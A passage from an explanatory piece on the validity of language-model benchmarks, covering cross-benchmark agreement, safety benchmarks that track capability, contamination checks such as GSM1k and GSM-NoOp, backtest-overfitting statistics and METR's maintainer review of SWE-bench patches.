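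A benchmark that copies the Arena's ranking also copies its faults, such as voters' taste for long answers. Arena users also ask more technical questions than people on the web do, according to Ni and colleagues. *LiveBench* (2024), which grades answers against known solutions, reports similar overall trends to the Arena and Arena-Hard but finds some models noticeably stronger on one benchmark than on another. It attributes this difference to the fact that style can't influence its grading. Under strict agreement testing, the difference would count against LiveBench.

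### How the choice of models changes the result

Perlitz and colleagues measured how much agreement depends on choices that benchmark makers seldom justify. On a set of 20 randomly chosen models, AlpacaEval had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena and 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three aim at similar abilities. The tau between the Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models the researchers included. Agreement was lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among randomly chosen ones, and the researchers write that "the top 3 models are almost never in agreement across benchmarks".

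They recommend four changes:

- Compare the new benchmark with an average of several established ones. They use each model's win rate, the share of other models that it beats.
- Use at least 10 models, drawn at random from the whole range.
- Judge the result against the agreement that other benchmarks reach with the same reference, instead of a fixed threshold such as 0.8. A benchmark passes if it is no more than one standard deviation below their average.
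- Report agreement separately for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

The first three recommendations together cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. This makes agreement figures more repeatable, but they can still measure the wrong thing. Drawing models from the whole range stabilises the correlation partly because the gap between weak and strong models then dominates it. The relative threshold is also lenient. If agreement follows a bell curve, about 84% of benchmarks pass, and if the existing benchmarks all follow general strength, a new one passes by following it too. Reporting neighbouring models separately is the most useful of the four recommendations because it shows how much agreement remains when models hardly differ in general strength.

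### A shared trend in numbers

Manheim and Garrabrant's equations for a common cause also describe two benchmark scores that follow a shared trend:

A = trend + a
B = trend + b

If the trend has a variance of 9 and the independent parts a and b have a variance of 1 each, the scores correlate at 0.9 across all models and at zero among models at the same point on the trend.

If all three quantities are normally distributed, the two benchmarks put 86% of random pairs of models in the same order. They agree on 64% of pairs that are one unit apart on the trend, and on 50% of pairs at the same point, which is the rate expected by chance. People usually consult a benchmark to choose among a few models of similar strength, where the agreement used to validate the benchmark is weakest.

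The parts a and b need not be noise. If A is a test of honesty, a may be honesty itself, and the trend may be the general skill that any test requires. B then correlates with A at 0.9 even though it contains no information about honesty.

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores are related once the trend is removed:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AT × r_BT) / √((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²))

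Here r_AB is the correlation between the scores, and r_AT and r_BT are their correlations with the trend. In the example, r_AT and r_BT are both √0.9, or about 0.949. Their product is 0.9, which equals r_AB, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be.

The formula assumes straight-line relations, which fail when scores flatten out near 100%. It also assumes an exact measure of the trend, but in practice researchers have to use a stand-in, such as a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. If the stand-in equals the trend plus an independent error of variance 1, its correlation with each score is 0.9. The partial correlation is then (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.47, even though the benchmarks share nothing but the trend. Using the average of A and B as the stand-in makes the partial correlation too low instead. What remains of A after subtracting the average is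 exactly the negative of what remains of B, so the partial correlation is −1. With an average of twelve such benchmarks, it is only −0.09.

As with the corrections for answer length, removing the trend can also remove part of what the benchmarks are meant to measure. If larger models are better at arithmetic because they are larger, correcting for size will hide some of the agreement between two good arithmetic tests.

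### Safety benchmarks that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how closely the benchmarks that developers cite as measures of safety follow general capability. If a benchmark follows it closely, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

They first built a capabilities score from twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. This sum, the first principal component, captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, after arranging the safety scores so that higher always meant safer.

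As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. These are their results for chat models available in 2024:

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervision of stronger systems, using questions on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognition of moral considerations | 82% |
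| ANLI | Resistance to misleading examples | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with human preferences | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusal of harmful requests in disguise | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical conduct in text adventures | −50% |
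| Sycophancy | Refusal to echo the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Absence of knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly capture general capability or training compute. A benchmark's research field is a poor guide to whether it does. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both belong to research on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause mistakes, but their correlations are 82% and −31%. ANLI's makers collected examples that fooled the best models of the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may have measured something distinct then, but stopped doing so as models improved.

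One of their cases has a known mechanism. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p, one form of the score is

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term concerns calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time but claims 80% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60% of the time looks worse, with a score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score correlated 95.5% with MMLU accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the square root of the calibration term alone.

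A low correlation with general capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues point out. Random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations need care too. WMDP scores track capability more closely than TruthfulQA scores do, but they fall as capability rises. Building a stronger model isn't enough to raise a WMDP score, so the benchmark is hard to misuse in that way, but it still mostly ranks models by general capability, in reverse order.

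The argument about range also applies to the high correlations. The 26 models ranged from Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and a benchmark that tracks capability across that range may still distinguish between equally capable models with different training. One possible rule is therefore to compare safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues discuss this rule but think such rules are too weak. For instance, BBQ, a test of social bias, includes an unambiguous half as a comparison for the ambiguous one. The unambiguous half had a correlation of 77% with capability, but developers including Google DeepMind still reported it as a safety result. Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of safety benchmarks publish the correlation with capability and design tests in which it is low.

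### One general factor or several

The 71% figure might seem to be separate evidence for a single underlying ability, but it is nearly a restatement of the average correlation. If k benchmarks all correlate equally at r, the first principal component accounts for a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With k = 12 and r = 0.675, this is 70%. Any cause that makes the twelve scores rise together will produce about the same figure.

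Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using factor analysis, a method psychologists use to look for a few hidden abilities behind many test results, they found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance. TruthfulQA and BBQ both belonged almost entirely to the reasoning factor, which fits what Ren and colleagues later found for TruthfulQA.

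With 29 models and 27 tasks, the evidence is thin, and the fit was poor by standard measures. A second, Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, gave broadly the same grouping.

These results may mean that models have a general ability, or a few broad ones, that they use on many tasks. Psychologists interpret human test results similarly, and human abilities measured this way do help predict school and job performance. But the results may instead mean that larger and newer models improve at many separate things at once, so that the common factor mostly reflects scale and date. Correlations alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the school example, height, vocabulary and running speed would share a strong common factor because all three increase with age.

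Scores rise with scale. Ren and colleagues' capabilities score had a rank correlation of 96.5% with training compute among base models, those without chat training. In Burnell and colleagues' data, larger models tended to score higher on all three factors, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.70. Neither result rules out a general ability, since more training could produce one.

Better evidence comes from changes other than scale. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). These correlations come from comparing different companies' models, so other differences between the models may be involved. Still, they suggest that abilities that improve together as models get larger may not improve together when developers change something else.

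### Unequal practice

Models also differ in how much they have been trained for a particular test. A developer can train a model on many questions that resemble a benchmark's without using any of the benchmark's own, so this is not contamination. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named this "training on the test task" in 2024. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) notes that a worse model may outrank a better one because it was trained more for that test.

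Their remedy is to give every model the same preparation. They took 61 openly available models with up to 14 billion parameters and trained each one separately for each of 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. This produced 1,464 trained models. They then compared the rankings.

| | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
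| Pairs of models in the same order, if none are tied | 76% | 88% |
| Average tau between mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau of NQ-Open (factual questions) with the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Afterwards, one principal component accounted for 86% of the variance.

Equal practice raised the agreement between benchmarks, but it should have lowered it if practice were the main reason that scores rise together. Models had evidently prepared for different tests to different degrees, which made their rankings differ more from test to test. Some disagreement that looks like a difference in talents is therefore a difference in preparation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single factor, which they call model potential, dominates the results.

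This supports the idea of a common factor but doesn't show what the factor is. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and scale alone could rank them consistently across that 200-fold range. Within a single model family, the first component's share was even higher, at 93%, as one would expect if the family's members differ mainly in size. Most of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests that small models can attempt, so the experiment provides little evidence about long tasks or the strongest systems. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's potential after special training is not what people get when they use it as released.

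### Agreement from question format

Models may also differ in how well they handle a type of question, whatever its subject. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared 88 benchmarks using 32 models. Scores correlated highly across almost all the benchmarks. The correlations depended heavily on whether the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false and on which collection they came from, and less on what the benchmarks were designed to measure.

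They propose comparing benchmarks through perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. A model trained on many texts of some kind will usually have low perplexity on similar ones. For each benchmark, they searched ordinary writing and computer code for words whose perplexity best predicted which models would score well. They kept the 1% of words most strongly related to the scores, then added words from this set to a regression one at a time until the fit no longer improved enough to justify another term. The chosen words form the benchmark's signature.

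Signatures separated benchmarks much better than scores did. Their average correlation was 0.285 for benchmarks with the same intended purpose and 0.087 for those with different purposes. Coding overlapped least with other fields. Some benchmarks meant to test logic were similar to tests of following instructions.

The method has the same weakness as Google's search for flu queries, because it compares potentially billions of words with the scores of only 32 models. Among a billion independent words with no relation to a benchmark, the best would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with its scores by chance. Wu and colleagues checked their regressions by predicting each model's score from the other 31. The average error was 0.075, compared with 0.180 for a plain average. If they had chosen the words using all 32 models before this check, it understates the error. Signatures made partly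 of chance matches would also overlap little, which could make benchmarks look more distinct than they are. But chance matches wouldn't explain why benchmarks with the same purpose have more similar signatures. The finding about question format comes directly from the scores, so it doesn't depend on the signatures.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. On the capabilities score of Ren and colleagues, for example, Llama-3 8B gets 1.10 and the much larger but older Falcon 40B gets 0.54, so the score reflects more than model size.

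Averaging suits an index meant to follow the shared trend. In the earlier example, a single benchmark has a correlation of 0.949 with the trend, and an average of twelve has 0.995, because the variation specific to each benchmark largely cancels out. Anything the benchmarks share besides ability does not cancel. If ten of the twelve are multiple-choice tests, skill with multiple-choice questions still affects the index, and adding more such tests does not remove that effect.

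The same averaging hides specific strengths. A model that gains three points on one of the twelve benchmarks and none on the others gains a quarter of a point on the index.

Principal component analysis adds a further difficulty because it derives the weights from earlier models' scores. A benchmark whose scores were unrelated to all the others gets a weight of zero, so a new model could improve a lot on it without moving the index. Weights can also be negative. Resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of −31% with capability in 2024. As a thirteenth benchmark, it would probably get a small negative weight, so making a model harder to jailbreak would lower its index. The average win rate that Perlitz and colleagues recommend avoids fitted weights, but it changes whenever someone adds or removes models, and the makers still decide how many benchmarks of each kind to include.

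In *Position*, a paper on the data that evaluators should publish, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw on the professional standards for educational tests. These require anyone who reports a single total to show that the parts of the test measure the same thing. They argue that benchmark totals can't supply this evidence, because they don't reveal whether models gained points through the intended ability, a formatting quirk or a leaked answer. They want developers to release each model's answer to each question.

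They suggest closely checking any question on which success is unrelated or negatively related to success on the rest of the benchmark. This is a good way to find wrong answer keys, but it also picks out questions that test a real ability earlier models did not gain along with the others. An index maker who deletes those questions will get a more coherent score that covers fewer abilities.

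## Tests that tell a proxy from the target

An index can be coherent and agree with every older benchmark while measuring something other than the ability it is named after. To detect this, an evaluator needs data on which the proxy and the target would give different results. The checks differ mainly in how much they change between fitting and testing. The mildest tests the index on a new batch of similar questions, and the most demanding compares it with an outcome people care about for its own sake.

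### Fresh questions of the same kind

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Writers saw three of the original problems and made up new ones with the same number of steps, without using a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out problems where the answers differed. After this and later checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

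The new problems closely resembled the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new ones were, if anything, slightly easier.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of mid-2024 hardly lost any. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more (a rank correlation of 0.6), which suggests that some had partly memorised it. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, which it could not have seen.

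Templates are an easier way to get new questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Of 25 models, 22 scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 took the same 100 originals, and every model would drop if those happened to be a little easier than a typical version. The published results also probably contain errors. For instance, Llama 3 8B and its chat version are both listed at 74.6% on the new versions, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals.

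*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, used the study as an example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that their drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, which treat the original questions as a sample too. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 open models, using a statistical model that gave each template its own difficulty. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and half of these eight changes were explained by the larger numbers in the new versions. A drop of a few points is hard to detect with 100 original questions, so the other 12 models' scores may have dropped slightly. But the results no longer support a general claim about language models.

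Fresh questions expose memorised answers and lucky choices among variants, but not proxies that the new questions share with the old ones. The ImageNet replication had this limitation. GSM1k's writers imitated GSM8K, and problems of this kind seldom mention a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model that simply uses every number would probably do equally well on both.

### Later models and other families

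An evaluator who has fitted a question subset or an index to past models needs to test it on new models as well as new questions. In a time split, the evaluator picks a date and uses only models released before it to make every decision, including which questions to keep, how many, and what weights to give them. The evaluator looks at the later models only after these decisions are final. If the evaluator changes anything after that, those models can no longer serve as an independent test.

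Evaluators usually interpret the result by comparing R² on held-out earlier models with R² on the later ones. This comparison can mislead if the later models' scores vary less. Suppose a method's predictions have a typical error of 2 points in both periods. If the earlier models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. If the later models' true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, R² is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, even though the predictions are as accurate as before. Evaluators should also report the error in points.

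One split also provides less evidence than the number of later models suggests. Suppose a change in training methods shifts the prediction error of all new models together, by an amount with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each model adds its own independent error of the same size. The average error of m new models then has a standard deviation of

√(4² + 4²/m)

This is 5.7 points for one model and 4.1 for thirty. Adding models from the same period can't bring it below 4 because they all share the same shift, so getting below 4 requires data from more periods.

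A time split on old data is also weak because the suite's designer already knows which models turned out to be strong and may unconsciously let that influence the design. Publishing a frozen suite and waiting for new models avoids this problem but takes longer. Neither version can detect a change that hasn't happened yet, which is why Google Flu Trends passed its test on a later flu season. Later models are also not always stronger, so a time split should go with a split by ability, like the one that raised the regression's error from 2.9 to 13.6 points on shortened benchmarks.

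Leaving out a whole model family tests for a different kind of dependence. Models from one developer often share training data, and many are versions of a single base model. Take 40 models in eight families of five, and hold out ten at random. The chance that a particular held-out model has no relative left among the other 30 is

(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) = 0.0015

A random split nearly always tests a method on models from the same families as those it was fitted to. Holding out each family in turn removes this overlap. If the error then rises, the method has learned something specific to one developer, such as a habit of formatting answers. Bowyer and colleagues found no rise when they did this with shortened benchmarks, even though the same method failed badly on stronger models. A family holdout therefore misses trends that all developers share. It can also understate a method's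 dependence on a family if models in other families learned from that family's answers.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Investors face a related problem when they choose trading strategies by backtest, which simulates how a strategy would have performed on past prices. A researcher can try millions of strategies on a computer and keep the best. To measure how often this choice fails, *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the strategy that performs best on one part of the data ranks below the median of all the strategies on the rest.

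To estimate it, a researcher makes a table with one column for each of N strategies and one row for each period, and cuts the rows into an even number of equal blocks. For every possible choice of half the blocks, the researcher finds the best strategy on that half and its rank r on the other half, where 1 is worst and N is best. The rank is then rescaled:

ω = r / (N + 1)
λ = ln(ω / (1 − ω))

λ is positive for a strategy in the upper half and negative for one in the lower half. The estimated PBO is the share of splits where λ is zero or less. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 splits (the paper prints 12,780).

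If past results contained no information about future ones, the chosen strategy would land in the lower half about 50% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, it did so 74% of the time. The selected strategies all had Sharpe ratios (average return divided by its variability) between 1 and 3 on the half of the data used for choosing, but about 78% of the ratios on the other half were negative. For a real investment strategy, the rate of landing in the lower half was 4%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything with a rate above 5%.

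The procedure can be applied to evaluation suites by replacing blocks with release periods. Suppose an evaluator divides past models into six cohorts by release date. For each of the 20 ways to choose three cohorts, the evaluator picks the candidate suite that best predicts the target quantity on those three, then checks whether it predicts worse than the median candidate on the other three. The evaluator counts how often this happens.

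Here is an invented example with four candidates, where the numbers are average errors in points:

| Suite | Each of cohorts 1 to 5 | Cohort 6 (newest) | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

In ten of the splits, the newest cohort is outside the half used for choosing. The evaluator picks A, which comes second on the other half, where its errors total 8, compared with 6 for B and 9 for C. In the other ten, the newest cohort is in the half used for choosing and counts against A, so the evaluator picks B, which also comes second on the other half. The chosen suite never falls below the median, so the estimated PBO is zero.

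Yet an evaluator who uses all six cohorts will pick A, which is the worst of the four on the newest models. The count doesn't reflect this because it ignores the order of the cohorts in time. Half of the splits include the newest models when choosing a suite and test it only on older ones, which nobody needs to do in practice. A time split, with cohorts 1 to 5 used for choosing and cohort 6 for testing, would have put A last.

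With six cohorts, the count is also rough, because the 20 splits are only ten divisions used in both directions, and they overlap heavily. Since the measure compares candidates with one another, a proxy that all of them share won't push any of them below the median. The measure is most useful for checking whether a choice among many candidates was mostly luck, provided the evaluator includes every candidate that was tried.

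### Breaking the correlation on purpose

The tests so far depend on a correlation breaking on its own. A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can break the correlation deliberately. A partial-input baseline shows only that the shortcut exists in a benchmark, so to find out whether a model depends on it, the tester has to write questions on which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether models use every number in a math problem, even when one is irrelevant. To build their dataset, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause to each problem that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

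| Model | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large to be sampling error. Mirzadeh and colleagues took them as evidence that language models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the extra clause, though some weaker models improved a good deal.

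*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many of the supposedly irrelevant clauses in Apple's GSM-NoOp test are ambiguous and that the models interpreted them reasonably. Apple had not released the questions, so the post tested models on new clauses that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 problems. The scores of GPT-4o and two newer Claude models fell about as much as those in the original study. GPT-5.5 then screened the clauses and kept the 117 it classified as truly irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change his total. On the remaining 117, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points.

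With 117 questions and accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the post's results rule out a 30-point drop on these questions but not a 3-point drop. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.5, used as the filter, may have discarded many fair but difficult questions along with the ambiguous ones, because a clause that leads one model into a wrong calculation will often look relevant to another. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the judging instead, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

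Some of the original errors are hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. When asked what a shopper should pay now, o1-preview took 10% off every price because the question mentioned that prices had been lower last year. A few examples don't show how many of the original clauses were fair, but giving the altered questions to people would help settle that. If people who can solve the original problem also agree on the answer to the altered one, the clause is fair, and a model that gets it wrong has made a mistake.

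Breaking the correlation between a proxy and its target can reveal a shortcut that has never failed in practice, which no amount of past data can do. The main limit of this method is that it finds only the shortcuts someone thought to test for.

### When ordinary accuracy predicts the rest

There is a good argument that such tests are often unnecessary. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy under changed conditions for more than 3,000 models, most of them for recognising images. It rescaled each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale, the models often lay almost exactly on a straight line. They lost accuracy under the new conditions, but the model that did better on the old test nearly always did better on the new one.

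An R² translates into a typical distance from the line, which equals √(1 − R²) times the spread of the models' scores.

| Change in conditions | R² | Distance from the line, as a share of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to its replication | 0.996 | 6% |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 13% |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 34% |
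| The same, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 68% |

For the replication, ordinary accuracy is an excellent guide even to small differences between models. For the wildlife models trained from scratch, it helps separate good models from bad ones but is of little use for comparing two that are close.

Miller and colleagues also report cases where the line disappears. In one, models had to detect tumours in images of breast tissue, and the new images came from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the old hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Heavily altering the training images reduced it, which would make sense if some models had learned how particular hospitals stain and photograph their slides.

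The correlation can even be negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and they prove a lower bound on the resulting error for a simple linear classifier. Among the chest X-ray networks, for example, those that did best at their own hospitals did worst in Indiana. In a mild example from language models, GPT-4o scored 2 points above o1-preview on the mathematics problems without an irrelevant clause and 14 points below it on those with one.

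An evaluator who uses ordinary accuracy in place of a harder test is relying on another past correlation, and ordinary accuracy may itself be a proxy. The evaluator can check the correlation by running a few models through the harder test. Models with almost the same ordinary score are the most informative, because a wide range of ability inflates R², just as it inflates agreement between benchmarks. If their scores on the harder test vary widely, the evaluator has to run both tests on each new model.

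### What maintainers would accept

The most direct check compares a score with an outcome that matters in itself. The automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified stand in for the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models released in 2024 and 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people, all of which the projects had accepted. They didn't know who or what had written each patch.

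The reviewers approved only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved gets 50%. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the models' test pass rates and their approval rates from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2, with a standard error of 2.7 on the adjusted figure. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the reviewers would have kept roughly half of the patches that passed the tests out of the project.

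Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The comparison also reveals differences between models with nearly equal test scores. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR describes GPT-5 as substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models.

An earlier METR comparison covered 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. The newer one is better evidence, but it is narrower in that the human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems.

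The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results can't show how large the gap is for the much stronger models of late 2026.

Automatic tests can also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's audits found, because developers write them to check one specific change. METR's main analysis assumes this never happens. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Correcting for the observed rate hardly changed METR's results, but a much higher rate would narrow the gap.

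An outcome comparison catches every difference between score and outcome, including those caused by shortcuts nobody anticipated. It doesn't show what caused them, so METR had to ask the maintainers for their reasons. It is also slow and expensive, and the outcome may itself be a proxy. A maintainer's approval is closer to good software than a passed test is, but the code may still be hard to maintain two years later.

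### How robustness tests wear out

A test under changed conditions works because nobody chose the model by its score on that test. Once developers use the test to choose between versions, the winner's curse applies to it too. A developer who tries 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of appearing to help, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one appear to help. Bailey and colleagues make the same criticism of tests on held-out price data, because the results don't reflect how many strategies the researcher tried first.

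A model trained on altered questions can learn only that specific alteration. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause that affected the answer. The model's score rose slightly on new problems with one extra clause but fell on problems with two. A model trained on GSM-NoOp might learn to ignore any clause that begins with "but". It would then correctly ignore a clause saying that five of Oliver's kiwis were small, but would also ignore one saying that five were rotten and he threw them away. Testers can make that rule useless by writing questions in pairs, with a clause that affects the answer in one and a similar clause that doesn't in the other.

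A test stays useful longer if it is kept private. Zhang, Da and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private, promised to publish it by June 2025, and held back some extra problems in case it leaked. However, testing a commercial model still meant sending the questions to its developer's servers. Even a test that never leaks can become less useful if developers see their scores after every attempt. The surest remedy is to build a new alteration of the test for each important decision and use it only once.

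| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions from the same source | Memorised answers and lucky choices among variants | Any proxy that the new questions share with the old |
| Half-and-half splits by cohort | Choices among candidates that don't hold up on other cohorts | Time order, and proxies common to all candidates |
| Time split | Relations that changed between earlier and later models | Changes that have yet to happen |
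| Leaving out a model family | Dependence on one developer's data or habits | Trends that all developers follow |
| Breaking the correlation on purpose | Reliance on a known shortcut, even one that has never failed | Shortcuts that nobody thought to test |
| Comparison with an outcome | Any gap between score and outcome | The cause of the gap, and faults in the outcome measure |
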